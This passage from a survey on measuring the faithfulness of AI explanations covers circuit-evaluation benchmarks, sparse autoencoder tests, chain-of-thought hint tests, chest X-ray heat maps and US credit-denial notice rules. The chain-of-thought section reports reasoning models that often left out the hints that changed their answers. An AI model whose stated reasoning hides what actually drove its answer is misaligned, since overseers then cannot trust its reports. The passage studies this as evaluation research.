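| Zeros | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 |
| Averages | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Values from the other sentence | 3 × 1 = 3 | −3 × 1 = −3 | 6/12 = 0.5 |

The circuit and the sentence are the same in all three rows. Replacing b with zero removes its whole effect, including the part that is the same for every sentence, while replacing b with its average keeps that part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A black baseline for images has the same problem.

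Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly determines the circuit's task. With zeros, the circuit for the "Mary" sentence must include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. With averages over similar sentences, it only has to choose the right name. They showed the effect on tiny transformers whose weights were set by a program rather than by training. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if zeros replace it, but not if values from another input do. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit that includes this connection as the correct answer, and concluded that three search methods failed to find the whole circuit. All three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the correct answer and the search used the same kind of replacement.

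The original test gave the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced single connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a related problem. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component can make a circuit look better than it is, because the component can then use connections that the search never identified.

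The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 200% and 50%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit, and that a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look accurate on average while matching the model poorly on many individual sentences.

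A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with those from any other input that should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied transformers trained to have very few connections, which makes their circuits unusually small and readable. These circuits did well when average activations replaced the rest of the network, but they were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing.

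### MIB and the search for better circuits

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixed the tasks, models and replacement values so that methods could be compared on equal terms. It uses four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks include arithmetic, school science questions and the sentences about names. The replacement values come from an altered version of each prompt.

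MIB computes faithfulness for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and plots it as a curve. Its first score is the area under the curve, which is higher when circuits do well at the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits are from the full model, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second.

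*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on MIB. The table shows its reported distances from the full model, except in the first column. That column measures how well a method finds the circuits in models where they are already known, so higher is better there.

| Method | Known circuits (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
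|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP with altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Isolating Path Effects | – | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

EAP with averages finds known circuits slightly better than EAP with altered prompts, but does much worse on GPT-2. The test uses altered prompts, which gives an advantage to a search that also uses them, as Miller and colleagues would predict. Isolating Path Effects, a competition entry that traces whole paths through the network, was among the best methods on GPT-2 and among the worst on Qwen 2.5. A method that works well on GPT-2, where many circuit studies begin, may therefore not work well on other models.

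MIB leaves open whether a higher score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. On all tasks but one, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, including when the model was wrong. They then checked whether the circuit that matched the model more often also had the better faithfulness score, which they based on the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's.

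The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs found by four common search methods. Other experiments used circuits made by swapping components in and out of published ones. Only the task about comparing years judged circuits by correct answers instead of agreement with the full model. On that task, the score was wrong for 4.4% of the pairs made by swapping when the replacement values came from other prompts, and for 53.4% when they were zeros.

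The 53.4% is hard to interpret because Geng and colleagues also used values from other prompts when they measured how well each circuit answered. If the replacement determines the task, a score based on zeros may be measuring something different rather than measuring the same thing badly. The 4.4% doesn't have this problem, and in those cases the better-scoring circuit's accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points lower than the other's. On a task about acronyms, though, the score was wrong for 7.8% of pairs, and the better-scoring circuit agreed with the full model 4 percentage points less often.

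Geng and colleagues blame the replaced values, which give components inside the circuit inputs they would never get in normal use. A circuit can then score well because it handles those inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the score had been wrong, the preference reversed in 96.

Statistical methods can quantify some of the uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers monitor the results and adapt the test as they go. But these intervals apply to one stated kind of replacement and don't show what would have happened with another.

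### Two analysts, two circuits

Mahale investigated how much such choices could change an analyst's conclusion, because the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit could be part of it. Mahale searched for the circuit behind GPT-2's completion of the sentences about names, using settings from published software, combined in thousands of ways. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

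Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement is harmless, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and accurate short summaries of a very small and a very large circuit can differ. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by their layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time on the same measure, so the searches were finding something real, but not reliably enough for two auditors to be confident of reaching the same conclusion.

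Different circuits may carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied the inputs. But when Mahale checked whether the circuits behaved alike, they showed almost no agreement beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results come from one small model and one task, and results from larger models may be more or less stable.

### SAEBench and its audit

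Sparse autoencoders raise a different problem, because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the activations with few features. *SAEBench* (2025) collects a wider set of tests, including these:

- *Sparse probing* trains a simple classifier to recognise something, such as a person's profession, from only a few features. High accuracy suggests that a few features capture the concept.
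- *Automated interpretation* asks one language model to describe a feature and another to predict from the description when the feature will be active.
- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features linked to one profession and checks that this harms the classifier for that profession more than the others.

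In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures and concluded that nobody should use the last two. On both, some autoencoders scored lower the longer they were trained. Repeating targeted probe perturbation at one setting on the same autoencoder with different random seeds changed the score by about 23% of its average.

Chanin ran a test on synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The correct features are known because a program generates the activations by adding up features from a list of 16,384. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the list and compared it with 35 trained ones. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the trained autoencoders ranked higher than the perfect one.

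A version of sparse probing with 113 data sets was the most reliable measure, with scores that varied by only 0.2% between seeds, but even it struggled to separate autoencoders with similar designs. On many of the other measures, the best of four designs was different for each of three training seeds, so a researcher who ran such a test once could easily mistake a lucky seed for an improvement.

Even reliable scores may be poor evidence that the features are real. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing and automated interpretation. *MIB* also found that sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the concepts a model uses. These results apply to today's autoencoders, and a better training method could change them.

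### Asking the model for its reasons

Language models can generate explanations of their answers in ordinary sentences, either after the answer or before it as a *chain of thought*. These explanations are easy to read and need no toolkit. But they are just more text from the same model, which may produce convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its answer.

The usual test changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate a version by Turpin and colleagues:

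1. Ask the model whether 3! (3 factorial) equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. It works out 1 × 2 × 3 and answers B.
2. Ask again, but add that the suggested answer is A.
3. If the answer changes to A, read the explanation. A model that mentions the suggestion passes. A model that only writes "3! = 3" fails, because it has left out what changed its answer.

Atanasova and colleagues use a similar test without hints. They insert a few words into the question, and if the answer changes, the explanation should mention those words.

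*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the hint test to models that write long chains of thought. When the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought disclosed that the model had used it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages serve only as a baseline for comparison.

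Edited questions can be as unnatural as sentences with missing words. *LIBERTy* avoids this by changing a concept instead of a word. It uses a causal model of how each text is produced, for tasks such as screening job applications. Changing one concept, such as an applicant's gender, also changes whatever depends on it, and a language model then writes a new text to match. The benchmark tests explanations that rank concepts by importance. Commercial models reacted much less to demographic concepts than other models did, probably because their developers had trained them not to.

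### Removing steps from the reasoning

Other tests edit the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots, and check whether the final answer changes. If someone tampers with a model's reasoning and the model then writes "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" but still answers 6, the written steps apparently did not determine the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty tried deleting steps in some more recent models. They combine two measurements:

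reasoning score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity comes from deleting a random fifth of the steps, and sufficiency from keeping only a fifth. Qwen3-8B, an open model, had a necessity of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.12 on school mathematics problems, so its score is 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.75. They also tested three leading models, which they do not name, on 500 examples of each task:

| Model | Mathematics: reasoning score | Mathematics: accuracy | Film reviews: reasoning score | Film reviews: accuracy |
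|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 93% | 0.87 | 97% |
| B | 0.86 | 84% | 0.22 | 87% |
| C | 0.01 | 95% | 0.00 | 97% |

The test does not establish that model C's reasoning is "decorative", as Basu and Chakraborty call it. A strong model may reconstruct a missing step, especially in school mathematics, and so reach the same answer even if the original steps had produced the original answer. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the same difficulty about Lanham and colleagues' tests. If a model can answer without a chain of thought, ignoring a mistake in one may only show that it relied on the question instead. Harder problems that the model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning would give a clearer result. Basu and Chakraborty describe their own results as preliminary.

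*Interventional Grounding Audits* describes a test for artificial logic puzzles that avoids some of this doubt. The test replaces a term in one premise with an invented word, runs GPT-4o again and checks which reasoning steps change. The puzzles come with complete proofs, which show in advance which steps ought to depend on that premise, but few real questions come with such a proof.

### Is this faithfulness or only consistency?

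Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and not with the process that produced them. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use one part of its network to choose an answer and another to write an explanation that fits it. It would pass every test even though the explanation did not describe how it chose the answer.

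Several faithfulness tests, compared on 11 open models and five tasks, gave different results for the same models and data. We would expect this if each test measures its own kind of consistency, but it would also happen if all of them were poor measures of faithfulness.

One reply is that the objection applies more to passing a test than to failing it. If a hint is the only difference between two prompts and the answer reliably changes, the hint must have affected the computation. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint therefore omits a real cause, whatever else contributed to the answer. To that extent, the test provides evidence about the model as well as its consistency. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not detect the hint's influence and so cannot be expected to mention it. That is a good reason not to call the model dishonest, but its explanation can still be inaccurate.

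Failures can be ambiguous, however. Atanasova and colleagues accept that inserted words may shift the model's attention to another part of the question. The explanation could then correctly name that part and still fail because it doesn't mention the inserted words.

Another reply is to define faithfulness by the effects of changes. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if contradicting its content shifts the model's prediction. A test that uses only the model's outputs can measure faithfulness in this sense directly. But if the contradiction goes into the prompt, it also adds new information, and the model might change its answer because it treats that information as true, even if the original explanation was invented.

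Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, is meant to reflect the model's process more closely. It uses Shapley values to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. If the answer "6" depended mostly on "3" and "!", the explanation should too. The method needs no hints or inserted words, but estimating the Shapley values still requires hiding parts of the input. By this measure, chat models were more self-consistent than the base models they were built from, and self-consistency had no clear relation to model size.

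The paper that introduced CC-SHAP does not claim that it measures faithfulness. Different calculations, such as "and" and "or", can have identical Shapley values, so a perfect match between the values for the answer and those for the explanation would not prove that both came from the same reasoning. Finding the circuits in an open-weight model might settle the question by showing which components produce the answer and which produce the explanation, but an analyst would first have to choose what to put in place of the rest of the network.

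## Chest X-rays: when an explanation is judged by what doctors expect

A chest X-ray classifier gives a probability for each finding on a list, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a *pneumothorax* (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Many commercial products show a heat map beside the prediction so a doctor can check whether the network used the right part of the image.

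Radiologists can outline most of these findings by hand, and researchers can compare heat maps with these outlines. But the outlines show where the disease is, and the network may have used something else.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022). They trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and Occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test images as the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

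Saporta and colleagues used two scores. *Overlap* is the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. *Hit rate* is the share of cases in which the heat map's strongest point, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, falls inside the reference outline. The main comparison used only cases in which the network had detected the finding, so that the maps weren't blamed for wrong predictions.

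Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' and its overlap 26.6% lower. The gap in hit rate was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. For three of the ten findings, the hit rates did not differ significantly. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', probably because it is hard to say where such a patch ends. The radiologists agreed best on an enlarged heart, but even there their average overlap with the reference was only 0.72.

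Heat maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the reason. The grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is roughly 140 pixels across, which is too large to trace a thin tube.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) later found a similar gap on the same images. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings in the Stanford images, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, its hit rates were 32.7% and 22.4%.

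General-purpose models can also point to a finding when asked. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) drew an 8 by 8 grid over the Stanford images, told each model which disease was present and asked for the square that showed it best. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time and GPT-4 39.1%, compared with 59.9% for Saporta and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps and 80.1% for their radiologists. Newer models have since replaced these GPT models. The test also doesn't measure how well a model explains its diagnoses, because a model that can find a disease when told it is there may have used other evidence to diagnose it.

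A high hit rate can mislead. GPT-4 scored 89.1% on enlarged hearts by consistently choosing squares near the centre of the image, where the heart usually is. A heat map that always highlighted the centre could also score well, regardless of which parts of the image the network had used.

### A wrong map or a wrong model

Suppose a network correctly reports a pneumothorax, but the heat map highlights a spot below the trapped air. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network has recognised the *chest drain*, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. It is dangerous because the network may miss the disease in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

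Saporta and colleagues describe this ambiguity themselves. A poor match with the outlines, and so a low hit rate, can come from a good map of a bad model, a bad map of a good model, or a bad map of a bad model. In the first case, the heat map correctly shows the model's shortcut. In the second, a hospital might reject a sound classifier.

Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show the problem. The network detected these devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Yet the map's strongest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases, compared with over 90% for radiologists. The map's grid may be too coarse for thin tubes, or the network may partly be recognising patients likely to have a device, for example because they were X-rayed in bed.

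Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, reply to Saporta and colleagues that a low hit rate may mainly reflect the model. They took a network that detects collapsed lung tissue and trained it further in two ways, once to move its Grad-CAM maps inside the radiologists' outlines and once to move them outside. The hit rate rose from 11% to 58% with the first kind of training and fell to 3% with the second, while the accuracy scores of all three networks stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the hit rate must depend at least partly on the model.

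The experiment does not show whether the extra training taught the networks to use different parts of the image or only to produce different maps while relying on the same evidence. Either way, a developer can raise the hit rate without making the classifier more accurate, so a high hit rate is weak evidence that a product is safe.

For some networks, the mathematics narrows the possibilities. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network averages its last feature maps over all positions and then takes a weighted sum. If M(u,v) is the Grad-CAM value at each cell before the method sets negative values to zero, up to a constant factor, then

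sum of M(u,v) over all cells = number of cells × (class score − constant)

The map therefore divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer. But each cell depends on a large area of the X-ray, so a strong value in one cell does not prove that the evidence lies directly beneath it.

### Changing the X-ray instead of asking a radiologist

An experiment can separate the two explanations. If a network relies on the drain, removing the drain from the image and leaving the lung alone should lower the score for pneumothorax. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, did this with an image generator that adds or removes a device while changing as little else as possible. They also planted the shortcut, so they knew in advance which networks should react most:

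1. They built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease also had the device. In the 50% set, the device gave no information about the disease.
2. They trained a classifier on each set.
3. They measured its accuracy on a test set with the same link between device and disease, and on a balanced set without the link.
4. They added a device to the images in the balanced set that lacked one, removed it from the others, and recorded the change in the classifier's probability.

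| Disease and device | Diseased patients with device in training | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, no link | Change when device removed | Change when device added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
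| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The accuracy columns use the same 0.5 to 1 scale as before. The network with the strongest pacemaker shortcut scored very well on data like its training data, but did little better than guessing when pacemakers were no longer linked to enlarged hearts. Removing the pacemaker from an image lowered its predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, although the edit was meant to leave the heart unchanged. The prediction of the network trained on balanced data hardly changed on average.

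The results for drains are less even. Adding a drain raised the probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because the generator left traces of the drain behind. The edits also have side effects. For the balanced pacemaker network, the increases and decreases cancelled out, but the probability for a single image still moved by 0.12 on average. A small change in one patient's result is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

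Generators can also learn the shortcut they are meant to test. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that an ordinary editing program sometimes removed a device when it was used to remove the disease, because the two often occur together. The team's program takes two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to keep. They used it to remove the pneumothorax while keeping the drain, and a classifier trained on biased data still predicted a pneumothorax. Comparing a heat map with an outline could not have proved this.

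These experiments need labels for the suspected cue, but such labels are scarce. CheXpert has none for chest drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector and keep only its most confident predictions. The detector scored 0.84 on a balanced test of 60 images.

Planted cues can test explanations as well as classifiers. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces its own explanations, including a typical picture of the evidence for each disease. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to training images of enlarged hearts, and the text was legible in the classifier's picture for that disease. It disappeared after they trained the classifier to avoid the cue. The explanation successfully revealed the cue, but the cue was easy to read and the developers were looking for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting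 Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concerns the harder case, in which nobody knows what to look for.

Even when a method highlights a suspicious cue, the network may not depend on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head that concentrated on text in the corner of the image in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold in those images and stayed about the same in the others. But when they switched the head off in a classifier trained on X-rays, only 4.9% of predictions changed for images with the corner pattern, compared with 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% of predictions for images with the pattern and 11.7% for the rest.

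Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut survives. The results fit equally well with a simpler account, in which the head responds to text but the diagnosis depends little on that text. They found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, where attending to high-contrast corners may have nothing to do with disease. Painting over the text and recording the change in the diagnosis, rather than in attention, would help decide between the two accounts.

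### Plausible maps beside wrong answers

Hospitals also hope that a heat map will warn them when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a score they call anatomical enrichment. The score is the share of the heat map's total that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest fills. If 90% of the map falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the score is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

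Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. At the training hospital, enrichment was no better than chance at telling correct findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network, it scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, enrichment scored 0.618 and confidence 0.685. When Chapagai and colleagues tuned an error detector at the training hospital and added enrichment to it, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site.

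Adding enrichment made the detector for the convolutional network worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, the network made slightly more errors when its maps were concentrated on the chest, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the network made fewer errors when its maps were concentrated there. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings.

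None of this shows that the maps are unfaithful. A network may mistake a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, and a faithful map will then highlight that shadow, which is inside the chest. Enrichment is also a crude measure of plausibility, because a drain lying across the lung counts as part of the chest. Comparing the map with an outline of the disease would be more precise, but in a false alarm there is no disease to outline.

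The results weaken the case for a common way of validating heat maps, which is to ask clinicians how plausible they look. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a lung disease classifier and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the score doesn't show how plausible the maps for wrong predictions would have looked.

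### What happens when doctors see the explanations

A reader trial measures whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of this kind with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

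Without AI, the participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out a sizeable benefit, but even at the top of that range the biased model would still have lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

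According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can reveal a real fault in a model and still fail to protect the patient, because the person reading it may not recognise the fault or act on it.

Later trials have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned each of 118 people to one of three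 kinds of explanation: LIME, relevance propagation or *counterfactual* images, which show how the picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The people who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the clearest benefit. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Part of the gain may come from seeing the same images a second time. The maps were unusually accurate, with a hit rate of 91%, so they may have helped by showing the radiologists where to look, which is useful whether or not the maps explain the classifier's answer.

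*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports another benefit, but the AI's advice in that study was always correct. Anything that persuades people to accept correct advice will make them more accurate, even an invented explanation. A trial must also include wrong advice to test whether explanations help people decide when to disagree with the AI.

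It also helps to include false explanations when testing explanations with clinicians. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the feature contributions in 10 cases and showed the results to clinicians without telling them. If real explanations improve decisions no more than shuffled ones, the benefit does not come from their content.

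### Whether explanations should match medical knowledge

Some researchers think doctors can use an explanation only if it is in medical terms. A red patch over the heart does not show whether the network responded to the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker in front of it. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, linked predictions of kidney disease in people with diabetes to passages from clinical guidelines and discussed a prototype with a panel of clinicians. Two themes of those discussions were whether an explanation suggests something to do and whether it connects to established medical knowledge.

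Others warn against judging explanations by whether they match what doctors expect. Baniecki and colleagues begin their paper with a remark by Samek and colleagues that a heat map "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition. If a classifier relies on bone density, a faithful map marks the bones. A hospital that chose an explanation method by radiologists' ratings would tend to pick one that marked the lungs, and so miss the classifier's reliance on bone density. The same preference could hide a real sign of disease that doctors do not yet know about.

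Both sides have a point, because clinical terms can help express an explanation even if doctors' expectations are a poor test of whether it is true. For example, an explanation can name the chest drain in words that any doctor understands, and a test such as Weng and colleagues' can then check the claim without asking whether the doctor finds it reasonable.

Designing the test still requires expertise, because someone had to know that drains treat pneumothorax to think of removing one. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes a way to find more cues that a model might rely on. Radiologists looked for catheters and other such cues in images generated to explain a model, then checked real X-rays for them. This shows that the cues are common in the data, and a further experiment on a particular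 classifier can show whether it uses them.

### Explanations made of concepts

*Concept-based explanations*, which come in several forms, are meant to meet both demands by describing what a network does in terms that experts use and then testing that description on the network.

A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a list of concepts chosen by experts and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. For a pneumothorax, the formula might be

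score = 3 × (visible lung edge) + 2 × (no lung markings beyond the edge) − 2.5

The model's last step, from concept values to answer, is as transparent as a scorecard. If the network estimates the concepts at 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.8, and the model reports a pneumothorax. A radiologist who sees no lung edge can set the lung-edge value to 0, which lowers the score to −0.9 and reverses the answer.

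The step before it is still a neural network, and it can produce misleading explanations in the same way that self-explainable graph networks do. It might learn to give a high value for "visible lung edge" whenever the image contains a drain. The explanation would then sound like a radiologist's but be false. To test for this, a researcher can remove the drain from the image and leave the lung unchanged. If the value for "visible lung edge" falls, the name of the concept is misleading. A researcher can also round every concept value to 0 or 1. If accuracy drops sharply, the decimals probably carried information that the concept names do not describe.

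For a classifier that already exists, *concept activation vectors* avoid retraining. A researcher collects X-rays with and without drains, records the network's activations in one layer for both groups, and finds the direction v that best separates them. For each image x, the sensitivity to the concept is

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

The result is positive if a small step towards "drain" raises the score. If this happens for 180 of 200 X-rays classified as pneumothorax, the concept scores 0.9. The researcher then repeats the procedure with random groups of images, because an arbitrary direction can also score highly by chance.

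Passing that check does not prove that the network relies on drains. If every example with a drain also shows a pneumothorax, the direction may represent the disease rather than the drain. The examples therefore need to include drains in patients whose lungs have re-expanded, and pneumothoraxes without drains. Like other gradient methods, the score can also miss a concept whose effect has levelled off.

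Both methods start from a list of concepts that people already have, so they can miss a cue that nobody thought of. Sparse autoencoders find features first, and the features are named afterwards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies this to a pneumothorax classifier trained on data in which every positive case had a drain. Given the X-ray patches where a feature is most active, an AI model rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (a clearly irrelevant cue, such as a device or an image border).

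The rating uses medical knowledge to name the feature, but it covers only where the feature is active. A feature can respond strongly to drains without influencing the diagnosis, like the attention head that responded to corner text. To test for influence, a researcher has to switch the feature off and see whether the classifier's answers change, especially for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

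## Credit denials in the United States: choosing a faithfulness test for a legal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that turns down an application for credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" in an *adverse action notice*. The same duty applies when a lender worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender needs to know why the model scored the applicant as it did.

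Congress added this duty in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues describe two aims behind it, and an invented reason would defeat both. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short so that they can improve or correct mistakes in their records.

### What the notice must contain

The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. Under the regulation, it is not enough to tell applicants that their score was too low. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points:

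- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may only give factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
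- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules require explanations to be faithful, even if they seem implausible. A lender may not replace "age of automobile" with a reason that sounds better, whereas a hospital is free to prefer heat maps that look sensible to doctors.

The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. The lender can also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. Both methods suit a scorecard, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs some other way to divide the score.

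### The rules since 2025

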